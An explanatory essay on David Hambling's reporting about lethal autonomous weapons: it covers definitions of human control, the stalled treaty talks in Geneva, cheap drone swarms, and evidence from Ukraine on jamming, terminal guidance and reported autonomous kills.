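# David Hambling on banning lethal autonomous weapons and whether they are inevitable

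## Hambling, autonomous weapons and the proposals to ban them

David Hambling is a British technology journalist whose book *Swarm Troopers* (2015) set out how small drones would change warfare. In *Change in the Air*, a 2018 report for a United Nations research institute, he wrote that the technical potential for fully autonomous armed drones "now exists and is proliferating". A limited search found no statement by him supporting or opposing a treaty against such weapons, though he may have made one.

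An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Diplomats call these weapons lethal autonomous weapons systems, and campaigners call them killer robots. States have discussed rules for them in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Some people doubt that a treaty could work even if states signed one. Drones are cheap, radio jamming gives armies a reason to build drones that need no pilot, and inspectors would have trouble checking who was obeying. Hambling's reporting is useful evidence on all of these doubts, even without a verdict on the treaty itself.

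Hambling has a physics degree from Bristol University and lives in London. According to a profile in National Security Journal, he has covered defence technology for more than 20 years, for outlets including Forbes, New Scientist, The Economist and Aviation Week. His first book, *Weapons Grade* (2005), traced consumer technology back to its military roots. In March 2018 he reported for New Scientist on American work towards drones that could kill without a human operator, and he drew on that article later that year in his report *Change in the Air*. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which studies weapons and arms control for governments and diplomats, published the report as his view, not the UN's. Hambling relied on open sources such as company announcements, military demonstrations and press reports. These are good evidence of what engineers have built and shown in public,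 but weaker evidence of what armies keep secret. His only comment on the law and ethics of lethal artificial intelligence was that people were still discussing them.

Arguments about these weapons often mix up four claims:

- Autonomous weapons will come into wide use.
- Nothing can stop that from happening, a treaty included.
- States might agree to a ban, but nobody could verify that they were keeping to it.
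- A ban would be wrong, for example because it would disarm only the countries that obey it.

A person can hold any one of these and reject the rest. Someone may expect autonomous weapons to spread and still want a law against them, much as people want laws against burglary without expecting it to end. The word "stop" is especially easy to misread. In publicity for *Swarm Troopers* carried by Vigilance Security Magazine, Hambling said that existing defences cannot stop drone swarms (groups of drones that coordinate with one another). He was talking about shooting drones down, not about whether governments could agree not to build them.

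### Who decides what: three drones and a truck

UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* reports that Laurent Gisel, who heads the arms unit at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defined autonomous weapons at a Geneva press briefing in August 2026 as weapons that "once activated, select and engage targets without further human interventions". He added that such weapons already exist. His definition does not require a drone or artificial intelligence, so it also covers a warship gun that tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it on.

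The word "select" is the hard part. Suppose a soldier has a small drone carrying explosives and wants to destroy an enemy supply truck on a road several kilometres away.

A soldier pilots an FPV ("first-person view") drone while watching through its camera. The pilot finds a truck, judges that it belongs to the enemy, and steers the drone until it hits. If the crew climb out with their hands up, the pilot can still turn away. The drone's weakness is its radio link. An enemy can jam it by drowning out the signal, which leaves the pilot with no control over the drone.

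With terminal guidance, the pilot still finds the truck, judges it a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the truck and steers the drone over the last stretch, and can continue if jamming cuts the link. A person chose this particular truck, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon by Gisel's definition, however sophisticated its software is. The pilot's judgement is usually slightly out of date by the time of impact, because the pilot may have lost the picture some seconds earlier.

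The third drone picks its own target. The soldier gives it an area, a time limit and a type of target, such as any military truck on a certain stretch of road in the next half hour. The drone flies there, compares what its camera picks up with the vehicles its software was trained to recognise, and attacks a match. The soldier has made those choices, but nobody has decided to attack this particular truck, and perhaps nobody has seen it. It could be a truck of the right model that an aid agency has borrowed.

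Drones differ in how long before the strike a person last judged the target, and in how much that person knew. At the briefing, Gisel worried about the gap between that judgment and the strike, because a fighter can surrender or be wounded, and civilians can walk into the area after the weapon has started its search. A pilot may notice these changes, but a soldier who drew a box on a map half an hour earlier can't unless the drone sends back pictures and somebody is watching them.

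In military terms, a weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack. Hambling noted in 2018 that military planners had long insisted on this, but had more recently moved towards a human "on the loop", who doesn't approve each attack but can step in. The third drone might well have someone on the loop, but that person needs a working radio link and enough time to object, and may have a whole swarm to watch. If the drone instead has to wait for approval before every attack, it has a human in the loop and falls outside the definition.

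Campaigners want the law to require "meaningful human control", which roughly means enough human understanding and judgement over each use of force. Governments have not agreed on an exact definition. A pilot who studies a truck for a minute before marking it would presumably meet this requirement, but it is less clear whether an operator who approves a new target every few seconds because the software suggests it would.

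UN Geneva's account of the August briefing mentions unconfirmed reports of "fully autonomous and AI-guided drones" on the battlefield, but an AI-guided drone may have only terminal guidance. There is less evidence for fully autonomous drones. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report of a Ukrainian test, two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. The source was a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry. As of August, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use.

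### What the campaigners and the Red Cross want

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots started on 23 April 2013 as a coalition of more than twenty international non-governmental organisations. Robohub reported that week that the coalition wanted a ban on developing, producing and using weapons that could find and attack people by themselves. A government that built such a weapon would break the ban even if it never used it.

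One argument for a ban is that it may be unclear who is responsible when an autonomous weapon attacks civilians. If a pilot attacks a truck full of civilians, a court can ask the pilot why. If an autonomous drone does, the soldier who launched it chose only an area and a type of target, and the programmers wrote software to target trucks in general. None of them decided to attack those people. Defenders of the weapons can reply that a commander already answers for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, and could answer for a drone in the same way. This reply is strongest when the commander could have foreseen the mistake, and complex software makes mistakes harder to foresee.

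Five years after the launch, the Campaign's coordinator still described the goal, in an article on the Human Rights Watch website, as a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, one made before armies have them. The article named six military powers that were spending money on weapons with less and less human control: the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The ban is harder to call pre-emptive now that the Red Cross considers some autonomous weapons to exist already. During the war in Ukraine, Peace News' *It’s time to stop the drift towards ‘Killer Robots’* described the Campaign as seeking a new treaty to ban autonomous systems that target humans, among others. A ban focused on human targets can allow a warship's anti-missile gun, which a ban on every autonomous weapon would prohibit.

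The UN and the Red Cross have asked for both bans and limits from the start. In October 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, called on states to agree a binding treaty with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". They wanted negotiations finished by 2026, as UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. On 25 August 2026, with no negotiations under way, they repeated the appeal and asked, in the text the ICRC published, for negotiations to begin "now". They warned that machines were close to targeting humans autonomously, which they called a moral red line.

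The appeal stopped short of a blanket ban, according to *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune. A blanket ban would make the third drone illegal whatever its target. Under a mixed treaty, states might ban a version that hunts for people but permit one that looks only for armoured vehicles, provided that it stays inside a small area, switches itself off after a set time and lets a person call it back. In August Guterres and Spoljaric didn't list which weapons should be banned and which permitted with limits. They had been more specific in their 2023 appeal, where, according to UN Geneva, they stressed that international law should prohibit machines capable of taking lives without human involvement. Guterres has long held much the same view, but this position doesn't settle how to treat weapons aimed at objects.

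A mixed treaty places fewer restrictions on countries whose armies already rely on automatic defences, so more of them might sign it. But lawyers would have much more to argue about, such as what counts as a small area and how the rules apply to armoured vehicles, which nearly always have people inside.

### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

States have debated autonomous weapons mainly in meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that 128 countries have ratified. The treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, such as incendiary devices and blinding lasers. Campaigners hoped to add one on autonomous weapons.

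The CCW decides by consensus, so in practice a single country can block a proposal that a large majority supports. An older Scientific American article, *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, blamed the failure to begin drafting a ban on opposition from the United States, Russia and a few other countries. American officials argued that their own policy already kept military personnel in control of these weapons, and that early regulation could hold back useful AI research. Talks failed again in December 2021. Fortune (2021) noted that even a successful protocol would not cover police use of autonomous weapons, which lies outside the CCW's mandate.

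Guterres and Spoljaric had placed their hopes in the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules. On the opening day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that the two countries looked set to resist such negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up about three quarters of its members.

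The UN talks ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

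*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International, gives the fullest account of how the text shrank. It began as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main passages were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed words. On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the building could explain, according to Løvold. Supporters then offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force to be decided later. Russia reportedly objected to "prohibitions and restrictions" and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

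Løvold's group wants a treaty, and parts of the story rest on what delegates said in corridors about a closed meeting. The Associated Press confirms the outcome and the complaints about both Russia and the United States, but the details in the newsletter implicate Russia more strongly. Løvold says the Americans whittled down the text along the way, but every objection in the final hours that the newsletter attributes to a named country came from Russia.

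The new mandate keeps the consensus rule, so either country can block a binding text in 2028 too. After the 2021 failure, campaigners told Fortune that a friendly state could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where countries vote and none has a veto. They also pointed to the treaties against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which willing governments negotiated outside the CCW. Russia, China and the United States have never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could well begin without them.

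## Why cheap drones would make autonomous weapons hard to prevent

Hambling's case in *Swarm Troopers* begins with the parts that small drones share with mobile phones, including a camera, a satellite receiver, a battery and a processor. Electronics companies spend billions of dollars a year making such parts smaller and better. Isegoria's *A drone is simply a smartphone with wings* (2023), a blog post about the book, quotes a description of a drone as "a smartphone with wings, and the wings are the cheap part".

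Armies buy electronics slowly because they test and certify everything and take years to agree on what they want. Hambling supposes that each generation of electronics doubles performance, and that a new generation reaches consumers every two years but soldiers only every six. Over twelve years, civilian performance doubles six times and military performance twice, so military equipment that began four times as powerful as its civilian rival ends up a quarter as powerful. The calculation is right for computer chips, but batteries and explosives have never improved that fast.

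From this Hambling concluded that small drones in large numbers would overtake big, expensive ones. Drone Wars' *Book Review* (2017) quotes his forecast that they would be "more formidable opponents" than the handful of Predators and Reapers, the large armed drones that the United States was flying at the time. Isegoria also quotes prices from his book *Swarm Troopers* (2015). A Reaper cost $14 million, while a Raven, an American drone that a soldier launches by hand, cost about $34,000, much of it for sensors. According to the book's blurb, phone technology would let anybody build drones for $1,000 each. The price of one Reaper would therefore buy about 400 Ravens or 14,000 of the $1,000 drones. A drone that has to find a person in the dark would probably cost closer to $34,000 than $1,000, at least at 2015 prices.

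Hambling's forecast about price has held up well. In *‘Swarm Troopers’ by David Hambling*, a review written during the war in Ukraine, Upadhyay credits him with foreseeing how cheap it would become to hit a target with a grenade. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports in *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a survey of 2025, that countries are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates than before.

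It is less certain that large numbers of drones will keep beating defences. *Review: “Swarm Troopers” by David Hambling* (2016) calls the book one-sided and suggests that the military might have solutions it wasn't sharing. A reply under the review, apparently from Hambling, said the military was working hard on countermeasures but was not hiding a "silver bullet". Ten years later, robotics researcher Cameron Nowzari complained in George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) that the US Air Force needs an expensive response to take down a $200 drone.

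### From cheap drones to drones that choose

*Swarm Troopers* discusses weapons that pick their own targets, but apparently not at length. A reader reviewing the book on the shopping site Desertcart says Hambling expected artificial intelligence to help drones find targets where an enemy was jamming their signals. Another reader there quotes his closing worry: "The question is who will be controlling those swarms". Drone Wars was disappointed to find "just one short paragraph" on the possibility of outlawing killer robots. One of the Desertcart readers dismisses arms control because anyone can buy the technology, but it is unclear from the review whether Hambling thought so too.

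Hambling discussed autonomy in more detail in *Change in the Air*, his 2018 report for UNIDIR. Deep learning, in which software learns to recognise things from examples, had previously needed chips that used too much power for a small drone. By January 2018 Intel was showing a $99 consumer quadcopter with a suitable chip on board. A drone used on Australian beaches could tell sharks from swimmers and surfboards about 90% of the time, compared with 30% for a human operator. Hambling reasoned that similar software could find vehicles, artillery or people in a particular uniform. That is plausible, although military targets may be camouflaged, and a false identification could kill people.

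The other ingredient is the swarm. In November 2020 Hambling explained to Lilliu (2020), in *Future Warfare and Swarm Drones*, a podcast, that the drones in a display over a stadium are not a true swarm, because a central computer tells each one where to go. In a true swarm each drone reacts to its neighbours, so one operator can send a thousand of them somewhere with a single command. He set out the rules the following March in a Forbes article, *What Are Drone Swarms And Why Does Every Military Suddenly Want One* (Hambling, 2021). They go back to a 1986 computer simulation of flocking by Craig Reynolds, in which every member of the flock does three things:

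- It keeps a minimum distance from its nearest neighbours.
- It matches their average direction and speed.
- It moves towards their average position.

Armies have good reason to want drone swarms. A 2018 US Army study, which Hambling cites, suggested that swarming would make attack drones at least 50% more lethal and halve their losses to defensive fire. But Reynolds' rules only cover how drones fly, so a swarm can fly itself while a person still chooses the targets. Hambling wrote that policy kept lethal drones under human oversight, but that since swarms are autonomous by nature, oversight "may become more of an optional extra for some".

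### The argument step by step

Put together, these works suggest an argument that Hambling does not set out in one place:

1. The parts of a small drone are civilian products, on sale almost everywhere. Hambling says this repeatedly.
2. Turning such a drone into an autonomous weapon is mostly a matter of software. Hambling comes close to this in 2018, when he describes consumer drones that already carry the right chips, but the word "mostly" is an addition.
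3. One person cannot pilot a large swarm, so the drones have to choose their own targets. Hambling says that the drones fly themselves. The part about targets is an addition.
4. Many states and armed groups can therefore build autonomous weapons. Hambling said on the podcast that anyone could develop an armed swarm, even a minor country, because it takes no great scientific establishment, as nuclear weapons do.
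5. Some of those who can build them will. This too is an addition. Hambling's nearest statement is the one about oversight becoming optional.

If all five hold, autonomous weapons will exist somewhere even if the law bans them. But they may not be common, and a treaty might still affect how many there are.

The claim about parts has the best evidence. In January 2018, thirteen small drones attacked Russian forces in Syria, mainly at an air base. Hambling put their cost at a few thousand dollars each. Their origin was unknown, and Russia said it had stopped them all. The drones steered by satellite toward locations chosen in advance, so they are evidence that a small force can afford a mass attack, but not that it can build a weapon that selects its own targets.

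Drone parts are sold everywhere but may still be made in very few places. Hambling's report cites an estimate that the Chinese company DJI had up to 75% of the American consumer drone market. On the podcast he said that DJI orders chips to its own specification, a million at a time, and that Western rivals struggle to match this. With so few large manufacturers, governments could put pressure on them, provided that the manufacturers' own governments were willing.

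Software spreads more easily, since a copy costs almost nothing, and it is harder to inspect, but it is also difficult to write well. Arthur Holland Michel, a UNIDIR researcher, told Hambling for another Forbes article, *‘If Human, Kill’* (Hambling, 2021), that autonomous weapons were still crude, and perhaps too unreliable to use even under existing laws of war. King (2024), in *Robot Wars*, likewise argues that scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do. Both judgements may soon be out of date. They also apply less to groups that don't care whom they kill, which can make do with software too poor for an army that wants to hit military trucks and spare an aid agency's.

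### One operator, many drones

The weakest step in the argument is the one from swarms to autonomous targeting. Flying drones and approving attacks are separate jobs, and the number of approvals depends on the number of targets. Suppose an operator needs ten seconds to check a target and approve a strike. If a hundred drones go after ten trucks, the operator can make all ten decisions in less than two minutes. Another hundred drones would add no decisions unless there were also more trucks.

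Ukrainian soldiers already work roughly like this. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes small swarms that run on software from an American startup, Swarmer. The drones coordinate the order and timing of their attacks, but a person decides whether to use lethal force. "You set the target and they do the rest", said an officer whose unit had used the software more than 100 times. These drones fall outside Gisel's definition of an autonomous weapon if "the target" means one particular vehicle, but they may meet it if the target can be everything in a certain wood.

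*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that armies can soon have salvos of drones that respond to some threats automatically under one operator's control, without full autonomy. It adds that a fixation on fully autonomous swarms misses this option. Supervision is still not easy, though, and engineers at George Mason University treat the question of how one person can manage a whole swarm as an open research problem.

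Cheap drones give armies a strong reason to automate flying and a weaker one to automate the choice of target. Jamming strengthens the second reason, because an operator can't approve a target when the radio link is down. A large enough number of targets also strengthens it. At ten seconds each, a single operator would need nearly 28 hours to get through ten thousand targets.

### Who would want them

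Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at RUSI, doubts that armies will adopt swarms for targeted killing, because of the cost. The Raven's price gives this some support. A cheap airframe becomes much more expensive once it carries sensors good enough to find and identify a particular person, and most of a swarm may be lost. Somebody also has to store, charge, program and launch the drones. In 2018 Hambling conceded that people who warn of killer swarms often understate these problems. He thought good design could solve them, and pointed to Harvard's Kilobots, which researchers can program and recharge all at once. Kilobots are desktop robots the size of a table tennis ball, though, and don't fly or carry warheads.

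The cost of a targeted-killing swarm is an objection only if something else does the job for less, and rich armies have paid a great deal to kill one person. *Swarm Troopers* reports that soldiers in Afghanistan sometimes fired $70,000 anti-tank missiles at individual insurgents behind cover. A cheap drone with a human pilot is a more likely rival to the swarm than such a missile. Where pilots are plentiful and their radios work, an army has little reason to pay for autonomous drones.

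Hambling's own history gives another reason to doubt that armies adopt whatever they can build. In passages that appear in Isegoria's *Nobody wants them when the war is over* (2023), he describes how the British tested a radio-controlled aircraft against their Mediterranean fleet in the 1930s. The ships fired at it for more than two hours without damaging it. The navy improved its guns and ordered more drones, but only for target practice. Hambling blames such decisions on a military establishment that loathes anything that competes with manned aircraft. His UNIDIR report mentions a 2007 survey in which a third of US Air Force pilots said they would rather leave the service than fly an aircraft by remote control.

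This resistance came from pilots protecting their jobs, not from any objection to machines that kill, and it delayed drones by decades but didn't keep them out. It also varies a lot between armed forces. Upadhyay observes that smaller states and less hierarchical forces, such as Azerbaijan, Ukraine and ISIS, have led the successful use of drones in most recent conflicts. An air force that resists drones can't stop its enemies from buying them. Somebody will therefore probably use autonomous weapons, and judging by the reported Ukrainian test, somebody already has. It is much less certain that large armies will come to rely on them.

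### Cheapness as a reason for a ban

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the same facts as Hambling to argue for banning these weapons. In 2017 he helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny armed drones hunt people down. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that the film was meant to show why such weapons are bound to be capable of mass killing, because "you can launch as many as you want". Killing ten thousand people with rifles takes many willing soldiers, but one person with enough money might be able to do it with autonomous drones. At $1,000 each, ten thousand drones would cost $10 million, less than the Reaper in Hambling's comparison.

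Requiring a person to approve every attack would mean that attacks again needed soldiers, or at least operators. The 28 hours that made approval seem a nuisance to an army are, for Russell, its main benefit.

Hambling largely accepts the danger. In 2018 he wrote that swarms could become weapons of mass destruction, "albeit unusually well-targeted ones", and on the podcast he described arguments for controlling them like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The campaign group Ceasefire.ca recommends his article on swarms in *Swarming drones bring new urgency to push for killer robot ban*.

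Others have concluded that because drones are cheap, countries should arm themselves. In 2015 nearly 4,000 researchers, including Russell, signed an open letter warning that autonomous weapons could "become the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", according to the Carnegie Council. University of Oxford's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* argues that if a weapon as cheap and effective as the Kalashnikov is coming, a country had better have it too, and that until a universal ban holds, "readiness for war cannot be wrong". This is a good argument for defences against swarms, but a weaker one for building swarms that hunt people, since the defences Hambling discussed on the podcast, such as microwave beams and interceptor drones, target machines rather than people.

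Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who co-founded the institute that funded Russell's film, disputes the claim that cheap weapons are unstoppable. He told Hambling for *‘If Human, Kill’* that biological weapons are also easy to make, yet stigma and controls have prevented their widespread use. The comparison makes a drone ban look somewhat more achievable than it is. Armies gave up little by forgoing biological weapons, because germs are hard to aim and can infect the side that releases them, but they want accurate drones.

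Tegmark suggested, more practically, that a ban would push drone makers to vet their large customers, as many companies already do with export-controlled technology. Vetting would do little about a hobbyist who modifies one drone, but it might do a good deal about a buyer who wants ten thousand, which is the scale Russell's fear depends on. Hambling commented in the article that legal controls "can only help", although much of the technology is already public or held by big companies. A government that builds its own drones has no supplier to vet it, and as Hambling had pointed out in 2018, its factory would look like any other that assembles consumer electronics.

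## Jamming and the evidence from Ukraine

An army with thousands of cheap drones can still let people choose the targets, but jamming makes that harder. The war in Ukraine is the best test of how much this matters, since both sides rely on small drones and constantly jam each other's.

The argument that jamming leads to autonomous weapons goes like this:

1. The pilot of an FPV drone needs a radio link to see and steer.
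2. The enemy jams the link, and many drones crash or miss.
3. A drone that can finish the flight by itself still hits.
4. Whichever side adds that ability gets more hits from the same number of drones.
5. Both sides therefore keep adding autonomy, until the drones choose their own targets.

Step 4 is a problem for arms control. Countries can sometimes agree to give up a weapon because each mainly fears the other's. But this software helps an army overcome enemy jamming, so the army would want it even if its enemy promised not to use such software. Step 5 is much weaker, because steering towards a target is a different task from choosing one.

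### Hambling's reports from 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 Hambling reported, in New Scientist and in Forbes, that Ukraine was using a drone that could choose its own targets, the Saker Scout. The quadcopter carried three kilograms of explosives up to 12 kilometres. It could recognise up to 64 types of Russian military object and kept working under jamming, according to *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, Robophilosophy's summary of the Forbes article. Soldiers could send it to scout an area and report back, or to find and attack targets by itself. Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* reported that company officials had confirmed the attack mode was in use. That mode makes it an autonomous weapon, much like the imaginary drone that hunts for trucks along a stretch of road.

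According to The Decoder, New Scientist called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot", although no casualties were confirmed and the drone attacked objects such as tanks, not people. The confirmation came from the drone's maker, which stood to gain from the publicity. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, found the coverage somewhat sensationalised but thought it might be partly true. It pointed out that artillery shells also kill soldiers without anyone ordering those particular deaths. But the operator of a Saker Scout in attack mode has less control than a gunner, because the operator chooses only the area the drone searches and not the point it hits.

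Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, called the use of autonomous weapons "logical and inevitable" that same month. He was not a neutral forecaster, since by February 2024 he was announcing Ukraine's efforts to build AI drones.

Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). In February 2024, Hambling wrote in Forbes that Russia's automated drones did not seem to have worked as planned.

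Around the end of 2024, Hambling wrote a Forbes article about FPV drones with AI guidance, which Euromaidan Press summarised in *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*. Small drones were destroying about twice as much enemy equipment as all other weapons together, but jamming brought down at least half of the FPVs before they reached a target. Developers said that drones with their software hit 80% of the time. A National Guard commander, identified as Michael, had tried such software a couple of times and found the results "quite inconclusive". The software could lock on only if the target stood out clearly from the background, which was especially difficult in summer. Michael thought it might work well against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

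Hambling concluded that these drones had gone from laboratory experiments to "viable if limited weapons" in 18 months. Ukraine had just ordered its first 3,000. He also suggested that such a drone could wait in ambush like a long-range anti-tank mine. That would need more autonomy than the other uses, unless a pilot watched the road, because a mine goes off under whatever drives over it.

### What a better hit rate is worth

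Suppose a piloted drone hits its target 40% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the last. An army then needs 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 drones on average to hit one target. If guidance software raises the hit rate to 80%, the army needs 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 drones, or half as many.

These illustrative rates are close to the reported ones. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of manually controlled drones had fallen to between 30% and 50%, and predicted 80% for drones with AI, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Hitting a target takes an average of 3.3 drones at a 30% hit rate and two at 50%.

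The software is cheap enough to be worth using. Hambling's article mentions a $100 computer that Ukrainian developers were using. If the drone costs $500, each hit costs $1,250 without the computer and $750 with it. At these hit rates, the army would break even only if guidance doubled the price of each drone.

The 80% figure is the doubtful part. Michael told Hambling that a skilled pilot with good equipment could do just as well. Even if he is right, the software could still help against jamming. If jamming brings down half of all drones and good pilots hit with 80% of the rest, the overall hit rate is 40%. Software that aims no better than a good pilot could double that to 80%, but only if it saved every drone that jamming would have brought down. If it saved half of them, the rate would be 60%, and hitting a target would take about 1.7 drones.

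None of this requires the drone to choose anything. WhoWhatWhy describes a test near Kyiv in which an operator locked a drone onto an old Lada. The drone then dived at the car by itself until the operator took back control just before impact, to save the car for the next round. A treaty against autonomous weapons would leave that drone legal, so an army bound by the treaty could keep all the savings in the example.

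The case for letting drones choose their own targets is stronger when jamming starts early in the flight. One Ukrainian manufacturer told the press in 2024 that the Russians were placing jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, which made it hard to stay in contact with a drone after launch. Another said in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target from 500 metres away. If jamming covers the last two kilometres of the flight and the software can lock on only from 400 metres, the pilot loses the picture 1.6 kilometres before the software can lock on. Terminal guidance can't help, because the pilot hasn't yet given the drone a target. Software that could search for targets by itself would solve the problem.

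### Drones on a cable

Armies found a simpler solution to jamming in the fibre-optic drone, which unreels a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera's pictures, so there is no radio link to jam. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, points out that wire-guided weapons are decades old. Russia began causing serious trouble with fibre-optic drones in mid-2024, when target-recognition software was still unreliable. By the following spring, Ukraine was hurrying to catch up.

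The pilot of a fibre-optic drone can watch the target until impact, which gives a human more control than terminal guidance does. Fibre-optic drones were the most successful answer to jamming in this war, at least up to mid-2025, and they kept a human in the loop. This seriously weakens the argument that jamming makes autonomous weapons inevitable.

Cables, however, add weight, limit the drone's range and can snag or break. Each drone also needs its own pilot, and pilots are scarce. A drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, who goes by "Walrus", says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that with autonomous drones a single operator could strike several targets at once, a significant advantage for an army short of soldiers. Russia also prioritizes killing Ukrainian drone operators, who would be safer if they could launch from farther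 away. The shortage of people may be a better reason for autonomy than jamming is, because cables don't solve it.

### From 2025 to early 2026

In 2025 Hambling reported on the GOGOL-M, a Ukrainian carrier drone with a six-metre wingspan that flies up to 300 kilometres and releases two small attack drones. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukraine’s $10K drone motherships* puts the cost of a mission at $10,000, compared with $3 million to $5 million for a missile strike, and says the attack drones find and destroy targets without human control. It quotes a more careful sentence from Hambling, who wrote that the crucial first step, "long-range autonomous drone delivery", had been taken.

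Delivery only requires the system to fly, since a person can pick out the targets in the article, such as parked jets and oil depots, before launch. One military operator said he set the waypoints and watched the system work, which he compared to a video game. If the attack drones really do look for their own targets, they are autonomous weapons, but the Institute for the Study of War thought it was unclear how autonomous the system was.

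On 2 June 2025, the institute judged that neither side had used AI drones at scale. It said drones with machine vision could follow a target but needed a person's help to tell targets apart. But it also cited reports that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 drones a day, in test groups of two to six, that detected and selected targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. The institute did not present this as established fact, and it is hard to know how often the drones really selected their own targets.

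Terminal guidance has spread since then. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* reported that only a small proportion of Ukraine's drones used AI to reach their targets in late 2024. Automatic tracking and guidance were increasingly common on both sides by the time of Euromaidan Press' article on killer robots, apparently from early 2026. Its reporters interviewed more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts, and concluded that nobody yet had a weapon that could handle everything from navigation to attack by itself. Walrus disagreed somewhat, saying that both sides had the capability but were not using it widely. He expected more of it within 18 months.

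Reliability was the main obstacle. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said AI-assisted drones still missed many tanks that people could see. The founder of a German company, Lancelot Systems, said its software identified Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That figure is the software's confidence that a picture shows, say, a tank, not its hit rate. The Russians had also started changing the look of their aircraft with paint and tyres to confuse software trained on ordinary pictures. Better software may overcome these problems quickly, and an army that cares little about mistakes could use the drones before then.

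Hambling expected people to stay involved, at least as supervisors. He told Forces News in an undated interview that one human would supervise "the entire swarm".

### A test near Bakhmut, and Ukraine's rule

Two news stories in the summer of 2026, neither by Hambling, suggested that drones had already killed people without anyone approving the attack. One, by Matthew Sparkes in New Scientist on 10 June, reported a Ukrainian test that took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line and killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Smith recounts in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that once the drones had switched to "Terminator mode", they sent back no video and nobody could call them off.

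If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons by any definition. But the story depends on one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who wants Ukraine to loosen its rules on drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed it. No video came back from the attack, so someone must have inferred the deaths afterwards, apparently from images taken by piloted drones sent to look. That is reasonable evidence that two soldiers died, but weaker evidence of how they died, because many other weapons were in use in the area.

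The test doesn't seem to have been a great success either. At a 40% hit rate, ten piloted drones would hit four targets on average. The comparison is rough because nobody has said how many targets were in the area. But Small Wars Journal calls the test a one-off, and an army that had found a much better weapon would probably have used it again. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the attack must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop.

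Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how to relax the ban. By the end of July Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, was saying that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. It is unclear whether the government has formally changed the rule, made an exception for tests, or reads it more narrowly than the summaries suggest.

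For his own current project, Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 drones to intercept attackers. The system has a human in the loop, but needs one only at the last step.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been operating autonomously. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says experts believe these were the first people Russia had killed without a human in the loop. Other outlets also carried the story, but they relied on the same investigation, so their reports add little evidence.

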